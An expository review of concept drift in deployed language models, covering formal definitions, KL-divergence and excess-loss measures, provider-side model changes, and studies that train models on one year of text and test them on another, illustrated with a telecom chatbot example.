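# Concept drift in deployed language models: what happens when the domain changes and the fine-tuned model does not

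## What drift means for a model that predicts the next token

Concept drift is a change over calendar time in the distribution that a machine-learning model has to predict. The term comes from research on data streams, where a model trained on earlier records has to handle later ones. Spam and fraud are the usual examples, since spammers and fraudsters keep changing their methods. A language model deployed in a business is in the same position, because its training text stops at some date and people use it on text they write afterwards.

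*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a *prefix*, the text so far, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce text, software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. *Pretraining* sets the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, by training it to predict the next token over a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples from one domain or task. Many operators then use the model for new requests without updating its weights, and a model used this way is called a *frozen model*.

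Suppose a phone company fine-tunes a model on its support transcripts, where "Activate your plan" is followed by "4G" nine times in ten and by "5G" once. For simplicity, assume each plan name is a single token and there is no third plan. The model learns exactly these probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. Then the company promotes its new network, and in the next year's transcripts the probabilities are 0.2 for 4G and 0.8 for 5G. The frozen model still gives 4G a probability of 0.9. The plan names come from *Online Domain-aware LLM Decoding for Continual Domain Evolution* (2026), in which Abu-Shaira and Shi built a telecom chatbot that adapts while it generates text.

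### A definition without a threshold

Abu-Shaira and Shi also supply a formal definition. Write $p_t(y \mid \pi)$ for the true probability, at calendar date $t$, that token $y$ follows prefix $\pi$. "True" refers to the text that the domain produces, whatever any model predicts. Drift occurs between dates $s$ and $t$ if

$$\exists\, \pi, y : \quad p_s(y \mid \pi) \neq p_t(y \mid \pi).$$

Drift can be as small as a change in the probability of one token after one prefix. In the phone company's case, the prefix is "Activate your plan" and the token can be either plan name.

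Abu-Shaira and Shi use $t$ both for a token's position in a text and for the time when the domain changes, so their formula, read literally, compares one token position with the next. Here, $t$ is always a date, and a prefix with $i$ tokens is $\pi_i = (x_1, \dots, x_i)$. This distinction matters because tokens depend on earlier tokens in any text, even when the domain does not change. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) also distinguishes dependence on earlier observations, as in any time series, from dependence on the date of observation, and counts only the latter as drift.

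A bigger difficulty is that the definition has no threshold. A change in a token's probability from 0.9000 to 0.8999 counts as drift, and so does a complete reversal after a prefix that only one customer types in ten years. Usage always shifts a little somewhere, so the definition will find drift between almost any two dates. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding Concept Drift* that where drift is continual, a correct detector should raise its alarm all the time, which makes it of little use. They argue for measuring how large the drift is.

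*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes another weakness in defining drift as a difference between the distributions at some pair of observed times. Two people can sample the same source over the same period at different rates, and only one of them may find drift. The paper instead treats the time of observation, like the data, as random. Drift is then present if two randomly drawn times have a nonzero probability of having different distributions, or equivalently, if the data and the time are statistically dependent. This definition excludes differences too brief to ever be observed, but it still doesn't measure how large the drift is.

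For a size, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define the magnitude of drift as a distance between the distributions at two dates. They leave the choice of distance open and name the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as one candidate. Applied to next-token prediction, it gives

$$\text{Drift}(s \to t) = \sum_{\pi} p_t(\pi) \sum_{y} p_t(y \mid \pi)\, \log \frac{p_t(y \mid \pi)}{p_s(y \mid \pi)}.$$

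The inner sum is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one after a single prefix, and it is zero when the two are equal. The outer sum averages over prefixes, weighted by how often each occurs at the later date. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the prefix "Activate your plan", the inner sum is $0.2 \ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 \ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.363$ nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, and going from the new one back to the old one gives 1.146 nats. Webb and colleagues wanted a symmetric measure, so in their experiments they used the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.541 here. KL divergence is also infinite if a token that now occurs had a true probability of exactly zero before, as the name of a plan would have before anyone invented it. Its advantage is that it appears in the loss of a frozen model with no further assumptions.

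Averaging can also hide serious drift. If a plan name comes next at only one in every thousand positions and the other 999 have not changed, the average drift is about 0.0014 nats per token. That looks negligible, but greedy output is now wrong four times in five at the one position customers care about. Webb and colleagues therefore treat the *scope* of a drift, the share of possible inputs for which the right answer changes, separately from its magnitude. Most changes that matter to a business, such as a new price, deadline or product name, are probably large in magnitude and tiny in scope.

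### Changed answers and changed questions

Let $x$ be a customer's request and $y$ the right continuation. Their joint distribution is $p_t(x, y) = p_t(x)\, p_t(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change. *Real drift* is a change in $p_t(y \mid x)$, so the same request now needs a different reply. Webb and colleagues give the example of tax law, where an amendment changes which taxpayers count as compliant even though the taxpayers have not changed. *Virtual drift*, or covariate shift, is a change in $p_t(x)$ alone. For example, if the company signs up many pensioners, questions about large-print bills become common, but the right reply to each question stays the same.

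Virtual drift can raise a model's error rate even though no fact has changed, because models fit common inputs better than rare ones and formerly rare requests may become common. A perfect model would need no update. The old training examples for these requests are still correct but too few, so the remedy is to add more, whereas real drift makes the old examples for the affected requests wrong and someone has to replace them.

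Authors disagree about how much of this the word "drift" covers. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), most existing definitions count any change in the joint distribution as drift. Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, in *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings*, use this wider definition for text streams such as news and social media posts. Abu-Shaira and Shi's condition concerns only the conditional distribution, so it looks like a definition of real drift.

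For a language model, the boundary between a change in what customers ask and concept drift is less firm, because the customer's request is itself a string of tokens. If more conversations open with a question about bills, the true distribution of the next token after "I have a question about my" changes. The formal definition covers all prefixes, so it counts this change as drift. The distinction holds only if the definition is limited to prefixes after which the model has to write, meaning those that include the whole request. The rest of the discussion uses this narrower definition.

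Whether drift is real or virtual also depends on what the prefix contains. The right continuation of "Activate your plan" depends on the company's current catalogue, which the prefix does not mention. If an operator pastes the catalogue into every prompt, the prefix includes the fact that changed, and the right continuation given that longer prefix may not change. The inputs now contain a different catalogue, but the rule "name the plan in the catalogue" is the same as last year, so real drift has become virtual drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) connects concept drift with the older idea of a hidden context, a variable outside the recorded input on which the right answer depends.

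A third quantity, $p_t(y)$, is the overall frequency of each answer, and a change in it is called *label shift*. Label shift is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because it can occur with or without real drift. Suppose 5G is the right plan for 80% of city customers and 10% of rural ones, and each request mentions where the customer lives. If the customer base goes from half urban to four-fifths urban, the share of 5G answers rises from 45% to 66% with no real drift. A new tariff could produce the same rise with the same customers, so counting plan names in the transcripts will not separate the two cases. Some authors reserve the term label shift for a stricter case, in which the answers change in frequency but the distribution of requests that go with each answer stays the same. By Bayes' rule, that usually changes $p_t(y \mid x)$ too, which is real drift. Webb and colleagues also list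 "prior probability shift", which many people use for label shift, as another name for real drift.

The meanings of words also change, sometimes over decades, though shifts can also take weeks or even minutes. Garcia and colleagues give the example of "awful", which was associated with "majestic" and "solemn" in the 1850s and with "terrible" and "horrible" by the 1900s. There is little evidence about the timing of such shifts. Across the 48 studies they reviewed, Garcia and colleagues found only one dataset with labelled drifts, and it tracked sentiment during a football match.

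### How drift unfolds in time

Drift is usually divided into four patterns. In *abrupt* drift, one distribution replaces another at once, as when the company withdraws the 4G plan at midnight on March 31. In *incremental* drift, the distribution passes through intermediate states, such as a monthly price rising from 20 to 30 euros in one-euro steps. *Gradual* drift mixes the old and new distributions. For example, some shops still sell the old contract while others sell the new one, and the share of new contracts grows until the old ones are gone. *Recurring* drift brings back an earlier distribution, as when a summer roaming offer returns.

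At a single token, incremental and gradual drift can be impossible to tell apart. An even mixture of the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) is (0.55, 0.45), and a smooth change from the first to the second passes through the same point. The difference appears in whole replies. Under gradual drift, a transcript that contains the old plan's name also contains the old price, so the tokens of a reply change together, whereas incremental drift produces replies that belong to neither the old state nor the new. Webb and colleagues formally distinguish the two, calling the mixing pattern probabilistic drift and using "gradual" for any change that stays small within every short window.

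"Abrupt" also needs a time limit, which Webb and colleagues say depends on the domain. For a deployed model, it makes sense to compare the length of the change with the interval between updates. A change spread over three weeks is abrupt for a team that retrains once a year, but a team that retrains every night can follow it step by step.

Researchers disagree about whether short-lived changes and predictable cycles count as drift. Webb and colleagues call a brief change such as the Cyber Monday sales "blip drift", and warn that a system which adapts to one may lose accuracy afterwards if it cannot restore the old model. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) reports a proposal to exclude momentary disturbances by requiring a new distribution to last for at least two time points. Webb and colleagues also classify the seasons as cyclical drift, while *Learning from Data Streams*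 reserves the word drift for unforeseeable change and treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept. The narrower view has some merit for a language model, because a returning summer offer need not make the model stale if last summer's transcripts were in the training data and the prompt contains the date.

### Why a rising loss does not prove staleness

The usual measure of a language model on a text is its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average. Call the frozen model's distribution $q$, with no date attached because its weights do not change. After a given prefix, its expected loss on new text is the cross-entropy of $p_t$ and $q$. Adding and subtracting $\log p_t(y)$ inside the sum splits it in two:

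$$-\sum_y p_t(y) \log q(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p_t(y) \log p_t(y)}_{\text{entropy of the new text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p_t(y) \log \frac{p_t(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence from } p_t \text{ to } q}$$

The entropy is the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have, so retraining cannot remove it. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the model matches the new distribution. Averaging both terms over prefixes gives the same split for a whole text.

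At deployment, the phone company's model matches the data distribution, so its loss equals the entropy, which is $-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.325$ nats. After the change, its loss is $-0.2 \ln 0.9 - 0.8 \ln 0.1 = 1.863$ nats. Of this, 0.500 nats is the unavoidable entropy of the new split, and the other 1.363 comes from the model being stale. Perplexity rises from 1.38 to 6.44, while a perfectly updated model would reach 1.65. The table compares this change with two other possible changes for the same frozen model.

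| True odds of 4G and 5G | Loss of the frozen model | Entropy (unavoidable) | KL divergence (staleness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1, at deployment | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.863 | 0.500 | 1.363 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.984 | 0.673 | 0.311 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

When the probabilities move to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss triples, and most of the new total is entropy. If the assistant always outputs the most likely token, it still answers 4G, which remains the best single answer. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, but a model retrained on the new transcripts would also score 60%. In the last row, the company has dropped 5G. The loss falls by two-thirds from its original value even though the model has gone from perfectly calibrated to slightly stale, so someone tracking the loss would conclude that things had improved.

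Virtual drift can raise the loss even when the model is not stale. Suppose 80% of the tokens come from plan requests, with an entropy of 0.325 nats, and 20% from open-ended complaints, with an entropy of 2 nats, and the model fits both perfectly. Its average loss is 0.66 nats. If complaints grow to half of the tokens, the loss rises to 1.16 nats, and updating the model cannot reduce it. More generally, Hinder and colleagues call the connection between model loss and real drift vague and dependent on the kind of model. They accept loss as a reasonable signal for when to update a predictor but reject it as a way to monitor change in the world.

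In practice $p_t$ is unknown, so we can't compute the entropy and KL terms separately. The KL term also includes more than drift, because a real model fits its domain imperfectly from the first day. We can instead estimate drift with *excess loss*, which is the old model's loss on a period's text minus the loss of a comparable model trained on that period. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measures it on web text. The subtraction cancels the entropy, and probably much of the initial misfit too.

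### Other things that people call drift

So far, $p_t$ has changed while $q$ stayed fixed, but $q$ can also change while $p_t$ stays fixed. A company that rents a model through a provider's application programming interface (API) does not control the weights. The provider may change the model or the systems around it without notice, which can change a product's behaviour even when the product's own code stays the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) classifies this as instability, separate from data drift and concept drift.

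Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to measure how common such changes are. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints of ten providers, asked for one token in return and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They counted a suspected change when the averages jumped and stayed shifted by an amount that was large compared with the endpoint's past variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability, and none occurred on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so the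 37 are shifts in output that could have either cause, and the actual number of either kind of change could be higher.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that a new version of a model can score better overall and still fail on some inputs that the old version got right. To the phone company this would look just like drift, because replies that were correct last month are wrong today. But the catalogue has not changed, so new training data would be the wrong fix.

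"Drift" can also mean random variation between runs. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent identical prompts to two models at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the output should therefore repeat. The number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. A perfectly repeatable model would score 0.03 with thirty runs, so 0.09 is closer to full repeatability than it appears. The study is small and compares only wording, so a harmless paraphrase counts as a new answer.

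The cause lies mostly in how servers process many users' requests together in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities over 50 runs of four models. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% by as much as 5%. The large variations were all in the middle range, because the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Rounding is therefore unlikely to change a 4G answer with a probability of 0.9, but it can flip a near tie between two plans from one run to the next. The variation does not trend over calendar time, and averaging over runs reduces it.

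*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses the same mathematics as the graded measure, defining a model's "language drift" as an expected KL divergence between the model and human language. It concerns reasoning models whose written reasoning becomes less like human text during reinforcement learning, so the model changes while the reference stays fixed.

An operator can distinguish most of these cases by saving a fixed set of prompts in the week of deployment and rerunning it several times at each check. If the results vary around a steady average, the variation is run-to-run noise. A lasting shift in the average means that the model or the system serving it has changed. If the average holds steady while the loss on new transcripts rises, the text has changed. Only a comparison with a model trained on recent transcripts will show how much of that rise an update could reverse.

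## Models trained on one year and tested on another

Comparing an old model with a recent one gives the excess loss for only one pair of dates. To measure how staleness grows, researchers split a dated collection of text into periods, usually years, train a separate model on each period, and test every model on every period. Ten years of text require ten models and a hundred tests. The results form a square matrix with a row for each training year $s$ and a column for each test year $t$.

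Each row of the table is a model trained on one year's text, and each column is a test year, so the training and test years match on the diagonal. The scores in a column compare models on the same text, which shows how much performance drops when the training data is older. A row shows how one model does on text from different years, as happens when a frozen model stays in use. Rows are harder to interpret because a later year's text may be harder for any model.

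By 2010, researchers had pointed out the value of splitting training and test text by date, but few did it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to Transformer language models. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on an equal amount of text that reached into 2018 and 2019, then tested both on documents from those two years. The older model's perplexity was 6% worse on one news collection, 16% worse on another and 8% worse on scientific abstracts, and the gap widened over the two years. Months with longer documents had higher perplexity anyway, so they compared the two models month by month instead of relying on the older model's perplexity alone.

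### Twelve years of web text

Thomas and colleagues filled in three full matrices with models pretrained from scratch. Their three corpora are all filtered selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. FineWeb-Edu covers 2013 to 2025, DCLM-Baseline 2013 to 2022 and Nemotron-CC v1 2013 to 2024. For each year of each corpus they trained a model with 411 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens, with the same architecture and settings throughout, so that only the text differed. For each pair of years they then calculated the excess loss,

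$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

where $L(s,t)$ is the loss on year $t$ of the model trained on year $s$.

In all three corpora, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly with the distance between them. For the same pair of years, the older model did worse on the newer text than the newer model did on the older text. Deployed models face the worse of these two cases because they are used on text newer than their training data.

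Old models have more excess loss on new text than new models have on old text. A plausible reason is that text from 2022 still mentions the people and products of 2015, while text from 2015 can't mention anything that came later. Later web text may also be better training material. A model trained on it would then do better on every year, which would raise the excess loss of old models on new text and lower that of new models on old text. The design can't separate these explanations. The evidence that excess loss grows with the distance between years is stronger, because averaging the two directions for each pair of years would cancel any general advantage of later text.

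Changes in the web account for only part of the shift, because the crawler changed too. In 2017 Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular domains. The number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply that year than in any other. A company's transcripts could change in the same way if it added online chat to its phone support. Machine-written text became an influence later. In the two corpora that run past 2022, a detector's estimate of it stayed flat until ChatGPT's release that November and then rose steeply, but most of the trends had started years before. The quality filters don't seem to explain the trends either, since average quality scores barely moved in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and Nemotron-CC's quality mix didn't change much until its last two years.

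Thomas and colleagues turned documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and tracked the average embedding for each year. Within a single corpus, the average moved about as far over the years as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. A corpus therefore changed over time roughly as much as it would have under a different filter.

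### Fine-tuned models and the temporal degradation score

Excess loss on the whole web is a poor guide to how well a model performs a single task. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) built the matrix of training and test periods for eight tasks, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on labelled examples from one period at a time, keeping the amount of data equal across periods within each task. The tasks included predicting a US politician's party from a tweet, a news article's publisher from its text and a Yelp review's star rating from its wording.

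They summarised each matrix in a single number, the *temporal degradation* (TD) score. Let $S(s,t)$ be the score on period $t$ of a model trained on period $s$, where higher is better. They first computed

$$D(s,t) = -\big(S(s,t) - S(t,t)\big)\cdot \operatorname{sign}(s-t)$$

for every training period, then fitted a straight line to $D(s,t)$ as a function of $s$. The slope of that line is the degradation for test period $t$:

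$$\text{TD}(t) = \left|\frac{\sum_s \big(D(s,t)-\bar D\big)(s-\bar s)}{\sum_s (s-\bar s)^2}\right|,$$

where $\bar D$ and $\bar s$ are averages over the training periods. The final TD score is the average of $\text{TD}(t)$ over all test periods.

The sign function is there because scores usually fall on both sides of the matching year. Suppose models trained on 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 score 60, 70, 80, 70 and 60 on text from 2018. A line fitted to those scores is flat, but the values of $D$ are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. Their slope is 10, which means scores fall by ten points for each year of mismatch.

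The TD score was 7.72 points for party affiliation and 5.46 for publisher classification, but only 0.26 for Yelp ratings. These scores are per period, which is one year for the political tweets and two for the news articles, so they don't give a rate per calendar year. The score also averages the forward and backward directions, so it would understate the loss in deployment wherever the forward penalty is larger.

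The table gives the four corner cells of each matrix, which Luu and colleagues also published. "Old" and "new" are the first and last periods of the dataset. The scores for summaries are Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The other scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. Both measures run from 0 to 100.

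| Task and periods | Old model, old text | Old model, new text | New model, new text | New model, old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's party, 2015 and 2020 | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 45.8 |
| News publisher, 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 94.1 | 52.4 | 88.2 | 71.3 |
| News summaries, 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 36.4 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 27.8 |
| How news frames an issue, 2009–10 and 2015–16 | 27.0 | 26.0 | 33.4 | 23.8 |
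| Type of name in tweets, 2014 and 2019 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| Type of concept in science abstracts, 1980–99 and 2010–16 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| Conference of an AI paper, 2009–11 and 2018–20 | 79.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 72.0 |
| Yelp star rating, mid-2010s and 2019 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 |

The party classifier trained on 2015 tweets did about as well as chance on tweets from 2020. Some of this is due to label shift, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the ratio had reversed by 2020. The rest could come from changes in what the parties talk about or in how their politicians write. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the language from changes in the task because they considered it too hard.

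These corner cells also test the forward penalty. For publishers, the old model trails the new one by 35.8 points on new text, and the new model trails the old one by 22.8 points on old text, so the penalty is larger when predicting forward, as it was on the web. The same is true of four other tasks. The pattern reverses for the summaries and for party affiliation, where the gap is 29.6 points forward and 45.6 backward. The forward penalty therefore seems common in fine-tuned models but not universal.

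#### New labels or new text

Continuing to pretrain a model on recent unlabelled text avoids the cost of new labels, but it helped less than new labels on most of the tasks Luu and colleagues tested. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on text from the first or last period before fine-tuning it on labelled examples. For party affiliation, extra pretraining on 2020 tweets raised the 2020 score of a model fine-tuned on 2015 labels from 48.4 to 50.8. A model fine-tuned on 2020 labels without the extra pretraining scored 78.0.

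There were exceptions. Extra pretraining on science abstracts from 2010 to 2016 raised the score of the scientific concept classifier with old labels from 57.2 to 66.8 on text from those years. Abstracts from 1980 to 1999 raised it to 66.4, so nearly all of the gain came from pretraining on science text, whatever its age. Predicting the conference of an AI paper was the one clear success. Recent text raised the score of the classifier with old labels from 72.0 to 86.0, slightly above the 85.0 that new labels achieved alone. Oddly, recent text and new labels together gave only 79.4, which suggests that the scores for this task are noisy.

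GPT-2 is an old and weak model, but Thomas and colleagues found a compatible result with a newer one, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned to classify the root causes of software vulnerabilities. With the same labelling budget, training on labels from the most recent year alone beat training on labels spread over all earlier years in each of the 20 combinations of year and budget, by 2.63 percentage points on average.

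### What a year does to the weights

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, repeated the yearly experiments with Google's T5 models in three sizes, up to three billion parameters. They expressed each result as a percentage difference from the average of all models on the same test year. On this scale, performance fell roughly in a straight line as the gap between the training and test years grew. A line accounted for about 90% of the variation for news text, tweets and party affiliation, but only 51% to 61% for predicting which conference an AI paper appeared at.

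The rate of decline varied far more than its shape. With the largest T5, each year of mismatch worsened perplexity by about 0.5% on news and 2.9% on tweets, and lowered the F1 score for party affiliation by 7.7%. A model can therefore still predict a domain's text well while getting much worse at a particular task in that domain. This fits the earlier point that averages over all tokens hide large changes at a few of them.

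The decline in performance is less linear across months than across years. Nylund and colleagues also trained 58 small models, one for almost every month of news from 2012 to 2016, and tested each on all 58 months. The models did best on their own month, but they also did slightly better than usual on the same month in other years. Measured as difference from the average, where lower is better, the mean score was −4.36 for a matching month, 0.04 for the same calendar month in another year, and 0.77 for pairs that shared neither month nor year. News text therefore has a seasonal pattern, but matching the calendar month helps much less than matching the exact month and year.

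#### Time vectors

The hundreds of fine-tuned models also allowed Nylund and colleagues to ask where a year is stored. Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ be the list of all weights in the pretrained model and $\theta_t$ the same list after fine-tuning on text from period $t$. The *time vector* is the difference,

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Each year's vector has one number for each weight in the model, recording how far fine-tuning on that year's text moved the weight. Vectors from nearby years pointed in similar directions, and the less similar two vectors were, the worse each model did on the other's year. The correlations between similarity and performance had absolute values between 0.63 and 0.87.

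If years lie along a path in the space of weights, a point between two of them might work for the years in between. To test this, they mixed the vectors of the first and last years, $j$ and $k$, and added the result back to the pretrained model:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\tau_j + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_k, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the pretrained model, 0.56 after training on 2012 and 0.60 after training on 2016. Its entries in the two time vectors are the changes from 0.50, which are 0.06 and 0.10. Their average is 0.08, and adding that to 0.50 gives a new weight of 0.58. Repeating this for every weight produces a model for 2014 without training on data from that year.

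The even mix worked well for party affiliation. Averaged over the years in between, it reached an F1 of 0.777, compared with 0.689 for the first-year model and 0.697 for the last-year model. Models trained on the right year reached 0.834, so the mix closed more than half of the gap to them. On news text the gap was tiny, and the mix closed a little over a third of it, lowering perplexity from 13.84 to 13.77, compared with 13.65 for models trained on the right year. On news summaries it closed less than a tenth of the gap. Tuning $\alpha$ for each year improved all three results.

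A deployed model needs the future, though, not the years in between. For this, Nylund and colleagues borrowed the logic of analogies. They took a task vector from the old year $j$, added the vector of a language model trained on unlabelled text from the new year $k$ and subtracted the vector of one trained on unlabelled text from the old year:

$$\tau_k \approx \alpha_1 \tau_j + \big(\alpha_2 \tau_k^{\text{LM}} - \alpha_3 \tau_j^{\text{LM}}\big).$$

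The resulting model outperformed the old one on both tasks that Nylund and colleagues tried, and by more as the target year moved further away, although the smallest T5 gained nothing on party affiliation. The published gains are probably overstated for practical use, because they come from trying a grid of values for the three multipliers and reporting the best result for each target year. An operator without labelled examples from that year could not choose the multipliers this way. Rescaling the old task vector, with no new text, also helped on many tasks, so not all of the gain comes from information about the new year.

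Averaging the vectors of all years does not work as well as training one model on all the years together. On party affiliation, a small T5 with averaged vectors had an F1 of 0.608 across the years, compared with 0.710 for the best single-year model and 0.785 for the model trained on all years.

### Whether a fixed model really gets worse

All of these results compare an old model with a newer one on the same text. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, argue that such comparisons show only that a newer model would be better, not that the old one deteriorates. The old model's score could hold steady for years, or even rise, while a retrained model's score rises faster.

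They therefore measured two things. With $s_0$ as the oldest training period, and averaging over all the later test periods available,

$$\text{Deterioration} = \operatorname{mean}\big[S(s,t) - S(s,s+1)\big], \qquad \text{Adaptation} = \operatorname{mean}\big[S(s,t) - S(s_0,t)\big].$$

The deterioration score measures how one model's performance changes across its row, starting from the first period after its training, and is negative if the model gets worse. The adaptation score compares models within one column and is positive if newer training data helps. The table gives the paper's F1 scores for RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, after fine-tuning on four tasks.

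| Task and years covered | Oldest model, first test period | Oldest model, last test period | Newest model, last test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restoring capital letters in news, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Section of a news article, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

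The oldest model's performance improved over time on two of the four tasks, but a newer model did better on all four. The only statistically significant decline was in classifying news sections, with a deterioration score of −3.7 points. The 2.5-point improvement on reviews was also significant.

The rise on tweets probably occurred because the 2019 tweets were easier, since every model scored about nine or ten points higher on 2019 than on 2018, whatever year its training data came from. Leaving out 2019 changes the average deterioration score from +3.2 to about −0.5. Reading along a row, from one test year to the next, can therefore confuse drift with a change in test difficulty, which is why Luu and colleagues kept the test set fixed. A steady score along a row can also hide how much retraining would help. In their figures, the news-framing classifier slipped only from 27.0 to 26.0 over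 six years, a decline its users would barely have noticed, while a new model reached 33.4.

Thomas and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, without web access, on two benchmarks sorted by date, and found opposite trends. On StreamingQA, which asks questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both models did better on later articles. On SCIDOCA, where a model has to match masked citations in a paper to the works they cite, both did worse on later papers. All of the news articles predate the models by years, so events after training can't explain the first trend. The models may have done better on later articles because more text about recent news was available for training. In the citation task, every work the paper cites is a candidate, so later papers would be harder if they had longer reference lists, whatever the model's age.

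#### The age of the labels and the age of the pretraining text

Agarwal and Nenkova deliberately used tasks whose correct answers don't depend on the date. For example, a person's name is still a name five years later. They studied virtual drift and largely excluded real drift, so their results are not evidence that a support assistant will stay accurate after its company changes its plans.

Within that limit, pretraining made a large difference. In the same kind of test, a network that started from random word representations had deterioration scores of −6.6 for names in tweets and −5.7 for news sections. Pretraining supplies vocabulary and background knowledge that a few thousand labelled examples can't. However, RoBERTa's pretraining text overlapped with the test years, and a model deployed today can't have been pretrained on text from the future. Agarwal and Nenkova checked some cases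 without overlap, using older word representations, and found no significant decline either.

Liu and Ritter (2022) studied a longer gap in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* CoNLL-2003 is a standard dataset of Reuters news from 1996 and 1997, used to train software to mark the names of people, places and organisations. They labelled a new test set in the same style, using Reuters articles from December 2020, and tested more than 20 models fine-tuned on the old data. A recurrent network from 2016 lost 20% of its F1 score on the new articles. BERT-Large lost 2%, while RoBERTa-Large and the three-billion-parameter T5 gained less than 1%.

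Liu and Ritter found no sign that the losses arose because researchers had tuned their methods to a test set they had reused for two decades. Each point gained on the old test set over the years corresponded to about 2.7 points on the new one, and most models did no worse on a fresh split of the old data. The age of the pretraining text mattered more. When they retrained ELMo, an earlier system of word representations, on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of news from 2011 and before, its performance loss on the 2020 articles shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%, with the 1996 labels unchanged.

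The difference in tasks explains much of why this result seems to contradict the finding that new labels help more than new text. What counts as a person's name has hardly changed since 1996, so a model can still learn the right rule from the old labels and lacks only familiarity with new names. The signs of a politician's party did change, and a model could learn the new ones only from new labels. Liu and Ritter also had no model trained on labels from 2020, so their results show that old taggers still work, but not whether new labels would improve them.

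The same distinction matters for *self-labelling*, in which an old model labels new text and a fresh model trains on both the old human labels and the machine labels. Agarwal and Nenkova found that this helped on all three tasks they tried. For names in tweets, RoBERTa's adaptation score was 1.8 with self-labelling and 1.4 with new human labels alone, although the self-labelled version had more training data. For news sections, the scores were 1.0 with self-labelling and 5.8 with new human labels. Self-labelling would probably fail under real drift, because a phone company's old model would label new requests with the old plan.

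### Which models hold up

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compared types of neural network on three tasks: telling male from female portraits in a century of American school yearbooks, predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews and sorting arXiv papers by subject. Their matrices differ from the others in that each model trained on all data up to a given date, as a company that keeps its old records would do. They defined *decay* as the difference between a model's average performance on the diagonal and its average on later periods.

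On two of the three tasks, the scores of the models that best fitted their own period fell fastest. Large convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in an image, averaged about 93% on yearbook portraits from their own period and lost almost 14 points on later ones. A small network with no built-in spatial structure started at 69% and lost only 7 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details that best separate the classes in one era, such as hairstyles, are also the first to change.

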